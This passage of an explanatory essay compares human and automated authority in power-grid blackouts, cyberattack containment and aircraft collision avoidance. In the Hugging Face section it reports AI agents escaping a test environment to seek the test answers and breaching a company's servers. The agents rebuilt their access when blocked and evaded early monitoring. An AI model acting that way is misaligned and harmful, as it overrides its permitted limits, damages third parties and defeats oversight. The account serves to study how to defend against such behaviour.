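The Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 megavars. According to Red Eléctrica, the voltage there was below 418 kV before the transformer disconnected and 424 kV afterwards. Each later disconnection elsewhere also removed absorption and left lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage and made more plants disconnect. Spain had little margin because its rules allowed the 400-kV network to reach 435 kV, above the usual European limit of 420 kV, but required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age.

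Some plants disconnected even though the voltage on the main network was within limits. The voltage was probably higher inside their local networks, where transformers adjust it automatically in small steps. EPRI gives a typical delay of 10 to 60 seconds before the first step, and the voltage on the main network sometimes rose by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds, so the transformers could be too slow to keep up.

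### Reactors that operators switched by hand

Spain had connected about 58 per cent of its shunt reactor capacity by 12:32. The panel concluded that manual switching took too long for operators to connect the rest in time. The operators had disconnected some of the unused reactors minutes earlier, during the swings.

Someone switching a reactor by hand has to notice the change in voltage, judge whether it will last, choose a reactor and send the command. Operators then normally wait to see the effect before switching anything else, because local networks take time to adjust. EPRI says that software that checks whether the grid would survive another failure typically runs only every five, ten or fifteen minutes, so after a burst of switching an operator may be relying on an outdated analysis.

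EPRI counted more than a hundred manual actions affecting voltage that morning. In one ten-minute period operators disconnected 17 reactors, connected five lines and changed the voltage setting of the direct-current link twice, an average of one action every 25 seconds. At that pace they could have completed about three actions in the 81 seconds after the voltage began its final rise, and none in the 24 seconds between the Granada disconnection and the separation from France and Morocco. The estimate is rough because several operators may have worked in parallel, but switching a few reactors could have stopped the cascade only if they had been very well chosen.

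Anyone who recognised the danger at 12:22 had a much longer veto window, and operators did use those ten minutes to reconnect reactors. Connecting all of them at once was risky, because the swings had already returned twice and pulled the voltage down each time, and another return could then have left it too low. Some of the generation was also hard to see. According to pv magazine, local network companies had no actual production data from generators below 1 MW, which were mostly rooftop solar.

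### Why automatic load shedding did not help

If a grid's frequency keeps falling, relays disconnect customers in steps until demand matches the remaining generation. In Spain, relays disconnected about 2,000 MW of pumps at hydroelectric plants when the frequency reached 49.5 cycles a second, and another 588 MW at 49.3. At 49, they began to cut off industrial customers and parts of local networks. The panel found that these schemes worked as designed in Spain and Portugal.

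The relays that cut off customers were designed for a shortage of generation, but this shortage arose because high voltage was making plants disconnect. Cutting off customers slowed the resulting fall in frequency, but it also left lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage further. The panel judged Europe's defence plans "not sufficiently equipped to prevent a fast, overvoltage-induced cascading collapse". The direct-current link made the shortage worse. Operators had set it to constant power to stop the swings, so it kept sending 1,000 MW to France while relays were cutting off customers in Spain.

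Europe's system for classifying grid incidents was also suited to slower events. The voltage in Spain was more than 10 per cent above normal for 16 seconds, according to the blog gruizlegal (2026), which reproduces part of the panel's report. An overvoltage has to last more than 30 seconds to count as a violation, so the one that brought down the grid did not qualify.

### Power plants or planning

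Red Eléctrica blames the power plants. Spanish rules require conventional power stations to control voltage dynamically, and the company says most of them, including the one responsible for the southern zone, did not absorb the reactive power they should have. It also says several plants disconnected while the voltage was within legal limits. By its account, there were "no signs or indications" at noon of what was to follow. In its response to the panel's report, Red Eléctrica (2026) said it had complied with the rules before, during and after the blackout.

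The panel's findings support part of this case. Several large conventional generators met their reactive power targets less than 75 per cent of the time, and the protection settings at many plants did not match the rules or the needs of the grid. But the rules did not specify how generators should respond to fast changes, and generators that missed their targets faced no financial penalty. The panel also listed the fixed-proportion renewable plants, the manual reactors and the narrow margin between permitted and disconnection voltages as causes. It found no single root cause and did not assign liability.

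Iberdrola and Endesa, which own many of Spain's power stations, paid for studies that suggest Red Eléctrica's planning contributed to the blackout. Rouco (2026), in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, simulated the grid as it stood at 12:30 and found that the area around one substation in Andalusia could lose 1,268 MW of generation before the voltage became uncontrollable. The three main disconnections in Rouco's account total 1,635 MW. The 1,268 MW margin would have been 2,758 MW if Red Eléctrica had kept as many gas-fired power stations running in Andalusia as it did two days later, or 2,964 MW if it had reversed the line and reactor switching it carried out between 12:00 and 12:30.

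The comparison with the switching reversed is of limited use because the operators were trying to stop swings that were themselves dangerous. The comparison with more gas-fired stations is more useful because Red Eléctrica could have scheduled them the day before. EPRI notes that one of the two plants due to control voltage in the south-west became unavailable that night and that Red Eléctrica did not replace it. Fewer large plants were controlling the voltage than on any other day that year.

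There had also been warnings, such as on 22 April, when the voltage in the south-west rose by about 20 kV in less than two minutes and some large customers lost their connection. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from the British energy research centre UKERC, calls the conditions on 28 April challenging but says they should not have been unexpected or unmanageable. *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout* (Giorgi, 2025) reports that the government's inquiry found fault with both sides, citing poor planning and premature disconnections. Bialek (2026) argues that the underlying cause was Spain's focus on building renewable plants rather than on adapting how it ran the grid.

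### Automatic switching and what Spain has changed

According to Power Magazine, the panel recommended automatic control of shunt reactors. According to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026), it recommended only that grid operators analyse the question in detail and consider a common European approach where appropriate. The panel's recommendations are voluntary.

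France's grid operator has automated the switching of about half of its reactors and similar devices, according to EPRI. In Sweden in 2022, a seven-second fault caused 35 such devices to switch automatically in quick succession, which helped prevent a collapse. Engineers have to set these schemes carefully, because devices that respond to the same voltage can overshoot. The panel's simulations showed that more spare capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the Iberian cascade, so automatic control of the unused reactors might well have prevented it.

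Spain has concentrated on the power plants. In June 2025 it changed the rules to allow renewable plants to help control voltage, according to a statement by trade associations in Strategic Energy. Red Eléctrica also keeps more gas-fired power stations running in Andalusia than before. It has asked for plants to spread scheduled changes in output over ten minutes, instead of the 100 to 120 seconds now required of newer plants, which would give operators more time to respond.

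### Ohio, 14 August 2003

More time does not help operators who don't know that anything is wrong. In August 2003 a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States and Canada* (US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004) traced it to northern Ohio, where FirstEnergy ran the grid. The alarm software in the company's control room failed at 2:14 p.m., and the operators did not notice.

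At 3:05 p.m. a high-voltage line sagged into a tree and disconnected. Two more failed the same way, at 3:32 and 3:41, although none of the three was carrying more than its rated load. Smaller lines then overloaded one after another. Just before 4:06 another major line failed and started a cascade that nobody could stop. It was over by 4:13.

FirstEnergy's operators therefore had an hour after the first of these lines failed, about 150 times as long as the 24 seconds in Spain. Neighbouring companies telephoned to ask about lines that seemed to have disconnected, but the control room's screens showed no problem. At 3:08 computer staff restarted a failed server without asking the operators whether the alarms were working again. The task force concluded that by about 3:46 only cutting off at least 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron might still have prevented the blackout. The operators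 did not do this, because they did not understand how bad the situation was until it was too late.

### The N-1 rule and the 30-minute limit

Since operators cannot intervene in a cascade, the N-1 rule requires grid companies to run the grid so that the loss of any one line, transformer or generator would not start one. Suppose two identical lines run side by side and each can carry 1,500 MW. If each carries 1,000 MW and one fails, the other must carry 2,000 MW and will soon fail too. An operator following the rule keeps the total at or below 1,500 MW, so that nobody has to react when a line fails.

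After one failure, operators must rearrange the grid so that it can survive another. North American rules in 2003 gave them at most 30 minutes, and the task force found that FirstEnergy exceeded this limit after losing its first line. The limit balances the time people need against the risk of a second failure in the meantime. In Ohio the second line failed after 26 minutes, so even operators who had kept to the limit might have been too late. In the Czech Republic in July 2025, a broken wire disconnected a line and a drop in generation overloaded others a couple of minutes later, according to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026).

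Red Eléctrica argues that the Iberian blackout went far beyond N-1, and lists twelve separate failures. But many of these were not independent, because by its own account each disconnection raised the voltage and caused others. Some of the twelve were therefore steps in one cascade. Rouco points out that Spain's rules require the grid to withstand the sudden loss of 3,000 MW after a short circuit, which is more than the roughly 2,000 MW that disconnected in the three large steps. An N-1 check also depends on its model of how plants behave, and a model that assumed the legally required settings would have missed plants that disconnected early.

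The rule also depends on operators being willing to spend money before anything has gone wrong. EPRI reviewed recordings of calls made between control rooms on the morning of 28 April. Red Eléctrica's operators knew the south was short of plants able to control the voltage, and they mentioned the market's price ranking of power stations as an obstacle to getting more. The recordings do not show whether they thought they had the authority to override it. The task force on the 2003 blackout was worried about a similar hesitation, and recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation if they cut off customers under approved guidelines.

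## Automated containment of cyberattacks and who approves it

Security teams disconnect computers to stop an attack from spreading, much as grid operators sometimes disconnect customers to save the rest of the grid. In either case, disconnecting the wrong thing causes an unnecessary outage. Security software can isolate a computer, account or network segment by itself, which is called automated containment. It can usually undo the isolation, so a company can let the software act first and have a person check afterwards.

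### From alert to recovery

Software raises an alert when it detects something suspicious, such as one account logging in to dozens of computers within a minute. In triage, an analyst or a program works out whether the alert is real and how serious it is. Somebody then decides what to do. Containment stops the intruder from reaching anything new, and recovery removes the intruder, replaces stolen passwords and brings systems back into service. Response time covers the steps up to containment, and software can take over any of them.

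The effect of containment depends on what the defender cuts off. An isolated computer usually keeps only its connection to the security service, which analysts use to examine and release it. Disabling an account blocks new logins, but an intruder who has already logged in may carry on until someone ends the open sessions. Many accounts belong to programs, and disabling one of those can stop every service that relies on it. Closing off a network segment affects every machine in it, including those the intruder never touched.

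Containment can backfire even when the alert is genuine. The *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that a malicious program may regularly check its connection to another machine and start destroying data if containment cuts that connection.

### How fast intruders spread

Security companies measure an intruder's speed by breakout time, the time between getting into one machine and moving to another. CrowdStrike (2026), an American security software company, put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, down from 48 minutes a year earlier, and the fastest at 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of entry, according to *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026). Microsoft says that ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals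 can demand payment, can now lock thousands of devices in less than five minutes.

Both companies sell faster responses, and their figures cover only the intrusions they saw. Breakout is only the intruder's first move to a second machine, so an organization that fails to respond within 29 minutes may still be able to limit the damage.

Comparable figures for defenders are harder to find because vendors tend to publish targets rather than measured times. CrowdStrike has for years urged customers to detect an intrusion within one minute, investigate it within ten and deal with it within sixty. A company that used the full hour would now be too late to stop the average breakout. Mitiga, another security firm, promises in *Under 3 Minutes* to respond in less than three minutes, including triage. An analyst who needs 20 minutes to check an alert would have nine minutes left to stop the average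 intruder, but would be far too late to stop the fastest.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its internal systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were running on its own models, whose hacking ability it was testing. The agents had escaped from the test environment and were looking for the answers to the test.

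The agents moved through several groups of Hugging Face's servers over a weekend. A reconstruction found about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. The agents spent roughly two and a half of those days inside the company's network. They averaged nearly three actions a minute, day and night, and nobody chose the individual steps. Forlini's (2026) *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* reports that most of the actions failed.

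No analyst could have judged those actions one at a time, but people had enough time to stop the intrusion as a whole. The agents took 4 hours and 53 minutes to get from their first foothold to full control of some servers, according to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), and stayed for more than two days after that.

Hugging Face's software, which uses a language model to sort security signals, connected several weak signals into evidence of a real attack. Containment still depended on a person, but the alert was not rated critical, so the on-call staff received no immediate page and the company lost valuable response time, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports.

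Staff eventually shut down the service the agents had entered through, cut off the agents' access and replaced the stolen credentials. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the incident, writes for SANS, a security training organisation, that staff rebuilt about a third of the infrastructure. They could not tell the test code the agents had scattered around from real hidden malware.

Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week". This keeps a person in the loop and shortens the wait. At their average pace, the agents would have taken about 30 actions in ten minutes. Paging someone quickly might still not have ended the intrusion. The agents rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one route, so disabling a single account would have done little more than delay them.

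AI also shortened the investigation. Hugging Face first gave its logs to commercial models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and did in hours what would usually have taken days.

OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop the agents on 27 June, when its monitoring software flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The alert had reached people, but they misjudged it. OpenAI later accepted that some early signals could have led to a faster response. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental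 attack* (2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were behind the breach, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

### Three designs for one alert

Suppose at 2 a.m. a hospital's security software detects an administrator's account logging in to one computer after another from the same server. The user may be an intruder, or a technician installing updates. The hospital could have set up its software in any of three ways.

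| Design | What the software does | If the attack is real | If the alert is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve first (in the loop) | Pages an analyst and waits | The intruder spreads until the analyst approves | Nothing stops working |
| Act, then let an analyst undo it (on the loop) | Isolates the server and pages an analyst | The spread from that server stops within seconds | The server is offline until the analyst releases it |
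| Act without review (out of the loop) | Isolates the server and records the action | The spread from that server stops within seconds | The server is offline until someone complains and staff find the cause |

Letting the analyst undo the isolation makes the veto window much longer, but reconnecting the server does not make up for the half hour that hospital staff spent without it.

Checking afterwards can become as routine as approving beforehand. If the analyst starts closing cases unread, the hospital will have moved to the third row of the table without anyone deciding to.

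### What a wrong decision costs a hospital

Whether to act first or ask first depends on how likely the attack is to be real, how much damage it would do while the analyst checks, and how much harm isolating a system by mistake would do. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

The analyst takes 20 minutes to check the alert and, if it was false, another 10 to reconnect the system. Once an intruder has spread beyond the first machine, they take over two more every minute, and each costs $5,000 to rebuild. If the intruder is as fast as the quickest that CrowdStrike recorded, who spread after 27 seconds, the hospital loses about 39 machines while waiting for approval and spends about $195,000 rebuilding them.

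Call the cost of spread *S*, the cost of a wrong isolation *C* and the chance that the attack is real *p*. Isolating first is cheaper on average when

*p* × *S* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means when *p* > *C* / (*C* + *S*).

| System | Cost per minute offline | Cost of a wrong 30-minute isolation | Isolate first if the chance of a real attack is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | $1 | $30 | 0.015% |
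| Patient records server | $2,000 | $60,000 | 24% |
| Login system for all staff | $5,000 | $150,000 | 43% |

The software should isolate a laptop on almost any suspicion. If an alert has a 30 per cent chance of being real, the software should also isolate the records server at once, but ask a person before isolating the login system.

The result for the records server is fragile because the cost estimate leaves out harm to patients, such as someone receiving the wrong drug while doctors cannot see a list of allergies. If the hospital allows for that harm by doubling the server's cost per minute offline, the threshold rises to 38 per cent and the software should ask for approval first.

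The answer changes more when the intruder moves at average speed. That intruder breaks out after 29 minutes, by which time the analyst has finished checking the alert, so waiting costs nothing and asking first is best for every system. If nobody finishes checking for two hours, however, the intruder has 91 minutes to spread and does $910,000 of damage, while wrongly isolating the login system for 130 minutes costs $650,000. Isolating the login system first is then worthwhile if the alert is more than 42 per cent likely to be real. Having someone awake to answer the page therefore matters about as much as how the software behaves.

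A hospital can also reduce the harm from false alarms. Disabling only the suspicious account would disrupt much less than taking the whole login system offline. Lee recommends planting fake accounts and systems, which autonomous attackers cannot easily tell from real ones. Legitimate users have almost no reason to touch them, so an alert from one is very likely to be real, and the software could isolate the source without waiting for human approval.

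### What pilots and products have shown

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, an American research centre that does much of its work for the government, sorts responses in a similar way. Its *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (2018) recommends judging each response by its benefit and by its regret, meaning the disruption it could cause. Blocking known malware has high benefit and low regret, and companies have let antivirus software do it for about two decades. The laboratory sees the best opportunity for new automation in responses with low regret and uncertain benefit, such as blocking a suspicious internet address that nobody in the organisation has ever contacted. Software can block such an address without strong evidence that it is malicious, because a mistake would cause little disruption.

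Where both benefit and regret are high, as when an attacker has compromised an essential website, the laboratory wants human oversight and would rather invest in preventing such attacks than in responding to them. Where the threat is doubtful and the response could do serious damage, it advises against automation until someone has investigated. It also noted that many organisations insist on reviewing their own automated responses but let a vendor's product take the same actions without knowing the logic behind them.

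The laboratory built a system along these lines for the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency. Johns Hopkins APL reported that the system cut response time from 11 hours to 10 minutes and that software carried out some responses in one second. That second includes no human decision because a person had approved those kinds of response in advance. A later pilot with state and local governments was also faster than manual processes, according to Johns Hopkins APL (2020). These times don't measure how often an automatic response disrupted legitimate activity.

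Microsoft has much more experience of automated containment. Its Defender software can isolate a compromised computer without approval, and the feature is on by default, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Defender Brings Automated Attack Disruption to Endpoints* (2023). Microsoft said that it had saved 91 per cent of targeted devices from encryption. It later reported disabling and containing 120,000 compromised accounts and saving more than 180,000 devices in six months. It also said that a customer's likelihood of having files encrypted had fallen by 300 per cent over 18 months, but a likelihood cannot fall by more than 100 per cent.

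Microsoft produced these figures itself, and counting a device as "saved" requires a judgement about what an attacker would otherwise have done. The figures don't include mistaken isolations. Microsoft says it guards against these by first running new detectors in an audit mode and letting customers exclude particular accounts and devices. Customers' security teams can also undo every automatic action. A hospital could use the exclusions to require approval before its login system is isolated, while letting the software isolate laptops by itself.

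### What NIST and CISA advise

American government guidance largely leaves each organisation to decide who approves containment. NIST's 2012 guide advises organisations to choose containment strategies in advance for each major type of incident, weighing possible damage against the need to keep services running. The examples for its 2024 Cybersecurity Framework include both security products that contain incidents automatically and responders who choose containment actions themselves.

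NIST is more cautious about automation that could shut down a whole system. It includes this option in its catalogue of security controls, but advises organisations to consider whether it conflicts with their need to keep operating. NIST also notes that automatic account lockouts are usually temporary, because an attacker could otherwise keep people out by entering wrong passwords on purpose. The Johns Hopkins laboratory lists lockouts as low-regret, but an attacker who knows the lockout rule can make them more disruptive.

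The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American government networks and infrastructure, puts speed first in responding to ransomware. Its *#StopRansomware Guide* tells victims to isolate affected systems immediately, and to take the network offline at the switches if several systems or parts of the network appear affected. In its 2021 playbooks for federal agencies, CISA asks responders to consider how containment would affect the agency's work. In 2025 CISA and Australia's cyber agency issued joint guidance on software that automates responses, which warns that such software must not act against normal network activity or get in the way of human responders.

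### When the defence causes the outage

On 19 July 2024, security software crashed millions of Windows computers without any attack. CrowdStrike had sent customers a routine update to the rules its software uses to detect threats. The new rules required 21 inputs but the software supplied only 20, so it tried to read memory it should not have. Because the software ran at the core of the operating system, this error crashed Windows.

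CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines failed, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. That is an average of about 109,000 for each minute the update was live. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

The CrowdStrike accident is relevant because containment software needs the same deep access to customers' machines and the same ability to act on all of them at once. It was not itself a containment error, since the software had not wrongly judged any computer to be infected. Customers could choose to run an older version of CrowdStrike's program, but the new detection rules went to everyone without any customer's approval.

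Withdrawing the update stopped further failures but did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Many could not stay running long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to restart them by hand and delete the faulty file. By 25 July CrowdStrike said that more than 97 per cent of its Windows installations were back online. A system designed to act first and undo the action later therefore needs a means of undoing it that the action does not disable.

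CrowdStrike promised to release such updates in stages and to give customers more control over when they received them. If the faulty rules had gone first to 1 per cent of the machines that eventually failed, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staged release delays protection for the machines updated later, and attackers can use the delay.

In 2010, an update made McAfee's antivirus program mistake a Windows system file for a virus and quarantine it. Many Windows XP computers restarted over and over, and some Rhode Island hospitals postponed non-urgent surgery. This failure was closer to a wrong isolation. Quarantining a suspicious file is a standard low-regret response, but not when the same mistake happens on thousands of machines in the same hour.

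### The 2026 dispute over approval

Attacks by AI agents have strengthened calls to let defensive software act alone. Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, wants to take defensive AI "off the leash" so that it can find and fix threats at machine speed. Some specialists also say that human approval isn't always advisable once a company runs thousands of AI agents, according to TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026).

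The number of alerts, as well as the speed of attacks, is an argument for removing human approval. An analyst who takes 20 minutes over each alert can handle 24 in an eight-hour shift. An attacker that tries thousands of routes could trigger far more than that, and a hospital can't hire analysts as fast as an attacker can start new agents.

Others expect defenders to remain more constrained than attackers. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders cannot use AI as attackers do, and quotes a maxim that offensive problems are technical while defensive ones are political. A defender who crashes a server by mistake has to explain the outage to the people who needed the server, whereas an attacker has only lost one target. In *Assume Autonomy*, Ferguson (2026) accepts that defensive systems are gaining the power to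 act, and urges security leaders to rethink authority, oversight and recovery before machine-speed decisions outpace human control.

Many proposals fall between these positions and grant authority selectively. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, would have companies decide how much authority to grant for each kind of action. Gibson (2026), in *Security teams can give AI more room to act*, reports a similar case for giving AI more freedom within built-in limits. Lee and his co-authors want each organisation to name in advance who may shut down its own agents.

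Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, argues in *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026) that attacks have been automated since at least the Morris worm of 1988, and that familiar defences, without AI, can stop even the fastest ones. Hugging Face's experience partly supports his argument. The agents exploited ordinary weaknesses, such as credentials with more authority than necessary, and fixing these beforehand would have required no fast decisions.

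Unlike the agents at Hugging Face, a worm repeats a fixed routine, so closing the one hole it uses can stop it. Hutchins stopped WannaCry by registering an internet address that the worm checked before spreading, which worked as an accidental kill switch. The agents at Hugging Face switched to another route when one failed, so defenders had to contain them repeatedly, which software can do faster than people can.

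Few people on either side of the debate want an analyst to approve the isolation of a single laptop. They disagree mostly about login systems, hospital servers and whole networks, where vendors' success figures give little guidance because they leave out false alarms. The weekend incident at Hugging Face doesn't show that human approval is too slow for those systems, because nobody received a request in time. Any organisation that requires human approval for disruptive actions needs someone who will answer at any hour and has the authority to take the system offline.

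## Collision avoidance in aircraft

Two systems that prevent aircraft from hitting each other or the ground divide authority between pilot and machine in opposite ways. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners works out how to avoid another aircraft and commands the crew to climb or descend. The crew must obey, even if an air traffic controller has told them to do something else, but on most airliners a pilot has to move the controls to carry out the command. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flies the aircraft itself, but only when it is too late for the pilot to avoid the ground, and the pilot can override it.

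### Five seconds for the pilot

TCAS exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates whether their paths will bring them too close. It first issues a traffic advisory, typically 20 to 48 seconds before a possible collision, which prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft but not to manoeuvre. If the danger remains, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed command such as "climb, climb". When both aircraft carry TCAS, their computers coordinate so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend".

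International standards allow a pilot five seconds to start responding and assume that the pilot then changes the aircraft's vertical speed gently, at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. An aircraft in level flight takes another 3.1 seconds to reach the usual target of 1,500 feet per minute, so the whole response takes about eight seconds.

If the command comes 36 seconds before the predicted collision, about 28 seconds remain for the climb or descent, and the aircraft moves roughly 700 feet up or down. If the other aircraft moves as far in the opposite direction, the two pass about 1,400 feet apart. An aircraft whose pilot takes ten seconds to start instead of five still moves about 600 feet, so the design tolerates a slow pilot fairly well, but not one who goes the wrong way.

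### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002 a Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft over Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 69 people on the Tupolev and both Boeing pilots. The times below are in UTC and come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

| Time | Seconds before the collision | Event |
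|---|---|---|
| 21:33:49 | 103 | Last moment at which an instruction to the Tupolev could have kept the aircraft as far apart as the rules required |
| 21:34:42 | 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller in Zurich starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both descend |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
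| 21:35:10 | 22 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio; the controller does not hear |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

Both aircraft had been cruising at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. The controller was handling all of Zurich's airspace alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a custom managers had tolerated for years. He was moving between two workstations to deal with a late Airbus, and maintenance had disabled the visual conflict warning on his screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision and tried to telephone him, but the maintenance had also cut off the direct phone lines.

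The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS. They switched off the autopilot within two seconds of the command and reached the required rate of descent after twelve seconds.

The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend on the controller's instruction when TCAS commanded a climb. The copilot, who had no official role on that flight, pointed out that the system was saying "climb". The instructor, who was in command, answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's second instruction ended the discussion. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left, so the instructor searched the wrong part of the sky.

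The crew had enough time to avoid this mistake. The copilot spoke three seconds after the command, with 33 seconds left. But the crew had no agreed rule for which instruction took priority. Their operations manual described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional aid, yet it also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS command. The pilots had never practised a TCAS manoeuvre in a simulator.

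Simulations by EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic management, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first TCAS commands. The altitudes suggest that they would also have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had ignored TCAS and stayed level, with the Tupolev passing about 1,100 feet below. Following a coordinated command can therefore be fatal if the other crew does not follow theirs.

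TCAS can reverse its commands if a crew goes the wrong way. It did not do so at Überlingen because its rules allowed a reversal only if the aircraft that would now be told to climb was already at least 100 feet above the other, and the two were descending at almost the same altitude. Engineers had developed a change to these rules before the accident. EUROCONTROL found that the change would have triggered a reversal, and that the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had followed it. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, lists better reversals for such cases among the improvements in the later version 7.1.

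### Obeying TCAS over the controller

Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, wrote this into its procedures. Pilots must respond immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Learmount reported in Flight International that EUROCONTROL also instructs controllers not to interfere with a pilot's response.

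One reason to put the computer above the controller is that the controller may have older and less complete information. The radar picture in Zurich refreshed every twelve seconds, so the controller told the Tupolev that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet when it had already dropped to about 35,600. He also could not know what TCAS had commanded until a pilot told him. The Boeing's crew reported the command 23 seconds after it was given, when he was busy with the Airbus.

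The pilots were in no better position to judge, because at night and at that height they could see the other aircraft's lights but could not reliably estimate its altitude or path. The BFU accepted that the pilot should in principle have the final decision, but thought the pilot had "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

The pilot is still in the loop, because an aircraft flown by hand won't climb until someone pulls back on the controls. But the rule leaves the pilot little to decide except whether the manoeuvre would be dangerous. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes guidance that a crew which does not respond becomes responsible for keeping the aircraft apart.

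### How often pilots comply

Pilots often respond weakly or not at all to TCAS commands, despite the rule. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, used a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace to compare aircraft's vertical speeds with those TCAS had commanded. They checked each aircraft eight seconds after the command, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react plus time for the aircraft to change speed.

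| First command | Cases | Followed | Too weak | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 29% | 41% | 24% | 3% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% | 4% |
| Stop descending | 282 | 69% | 23% | 3% | 0% | 5% |
| Stop climbing | 342 | 62% | 32% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| All four | 894 | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% | 4% |

An earlier analysis, *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), appeared to show worse compliance, classifying 34 per cent of responses as opposite to the command. Its method made no allowance for reaction time, so an aircraft climbing fast when TCAS commanded it to level off could count as disobeying because it was still climbing eight seconds later.

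Pilots were following only 21 per cent of the climb commands still in force after twelve seconds, so slow responses do not explain all the remaining failures. The radar data are imprecise because the tracking software updates only every four seconds, and they cannot show why a pilot did not comply.

EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* reports a survey of 3,800 pilots, who said they had not followed 15 per cent of commands. The main reason, given in 45 per cent of those cases, was that they could see the other aircraft. In daylight they may often be right that no collision is coming. Most TCAS commands in Europe tell a crew to level off, and many of these go to aircraft that were about to level off anyway, 1,000 feet apart. TCAS reacts to the aircraft's speed and cannot take into account that the crews intend to level off. But a pilot who gets used to discounting such commands may also discount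 one that is needed to prevent a collision.

Pilots also get little practice. In the radar data, an aircraft received a command about once every 6,600 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one roughly every eight years.

### Autopilots that fly the manoeuvre

The Airbus A380 and A350 can fly the climb or descent that TCAS commands without any action by the pilot, partly because Airbus feared that crews would react too slowly or wrongly, according to 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*. The aircraft now follows TCAS by default, but a pilot can still disconnect the autopilot, which moves the crew from in the loop to on the loop.

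Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* recommends this function together with another that prevents unnecessary alerts by slowing an aircraft's climb or descent as it approaches its assigned altitude when other traffic is near. TCAS is then less likely to predict a collision. Fewer needless commands should make pilots more willing to trust the rest. Bainbridge would have recognised the drawback of the automatic manoeuvre, which is that pilots who never fly it by hand will be less prepared when the autopilot is off.

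### Auto GCAS and the ground

Fighter pilots deliberately fly low and dive steeply, and sometimes they fly a working aircraft into the ground. They may be concentrating on a target, lose their sense of which way is up, or black out in a tight turn. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed Auto GCAS to prevent them.

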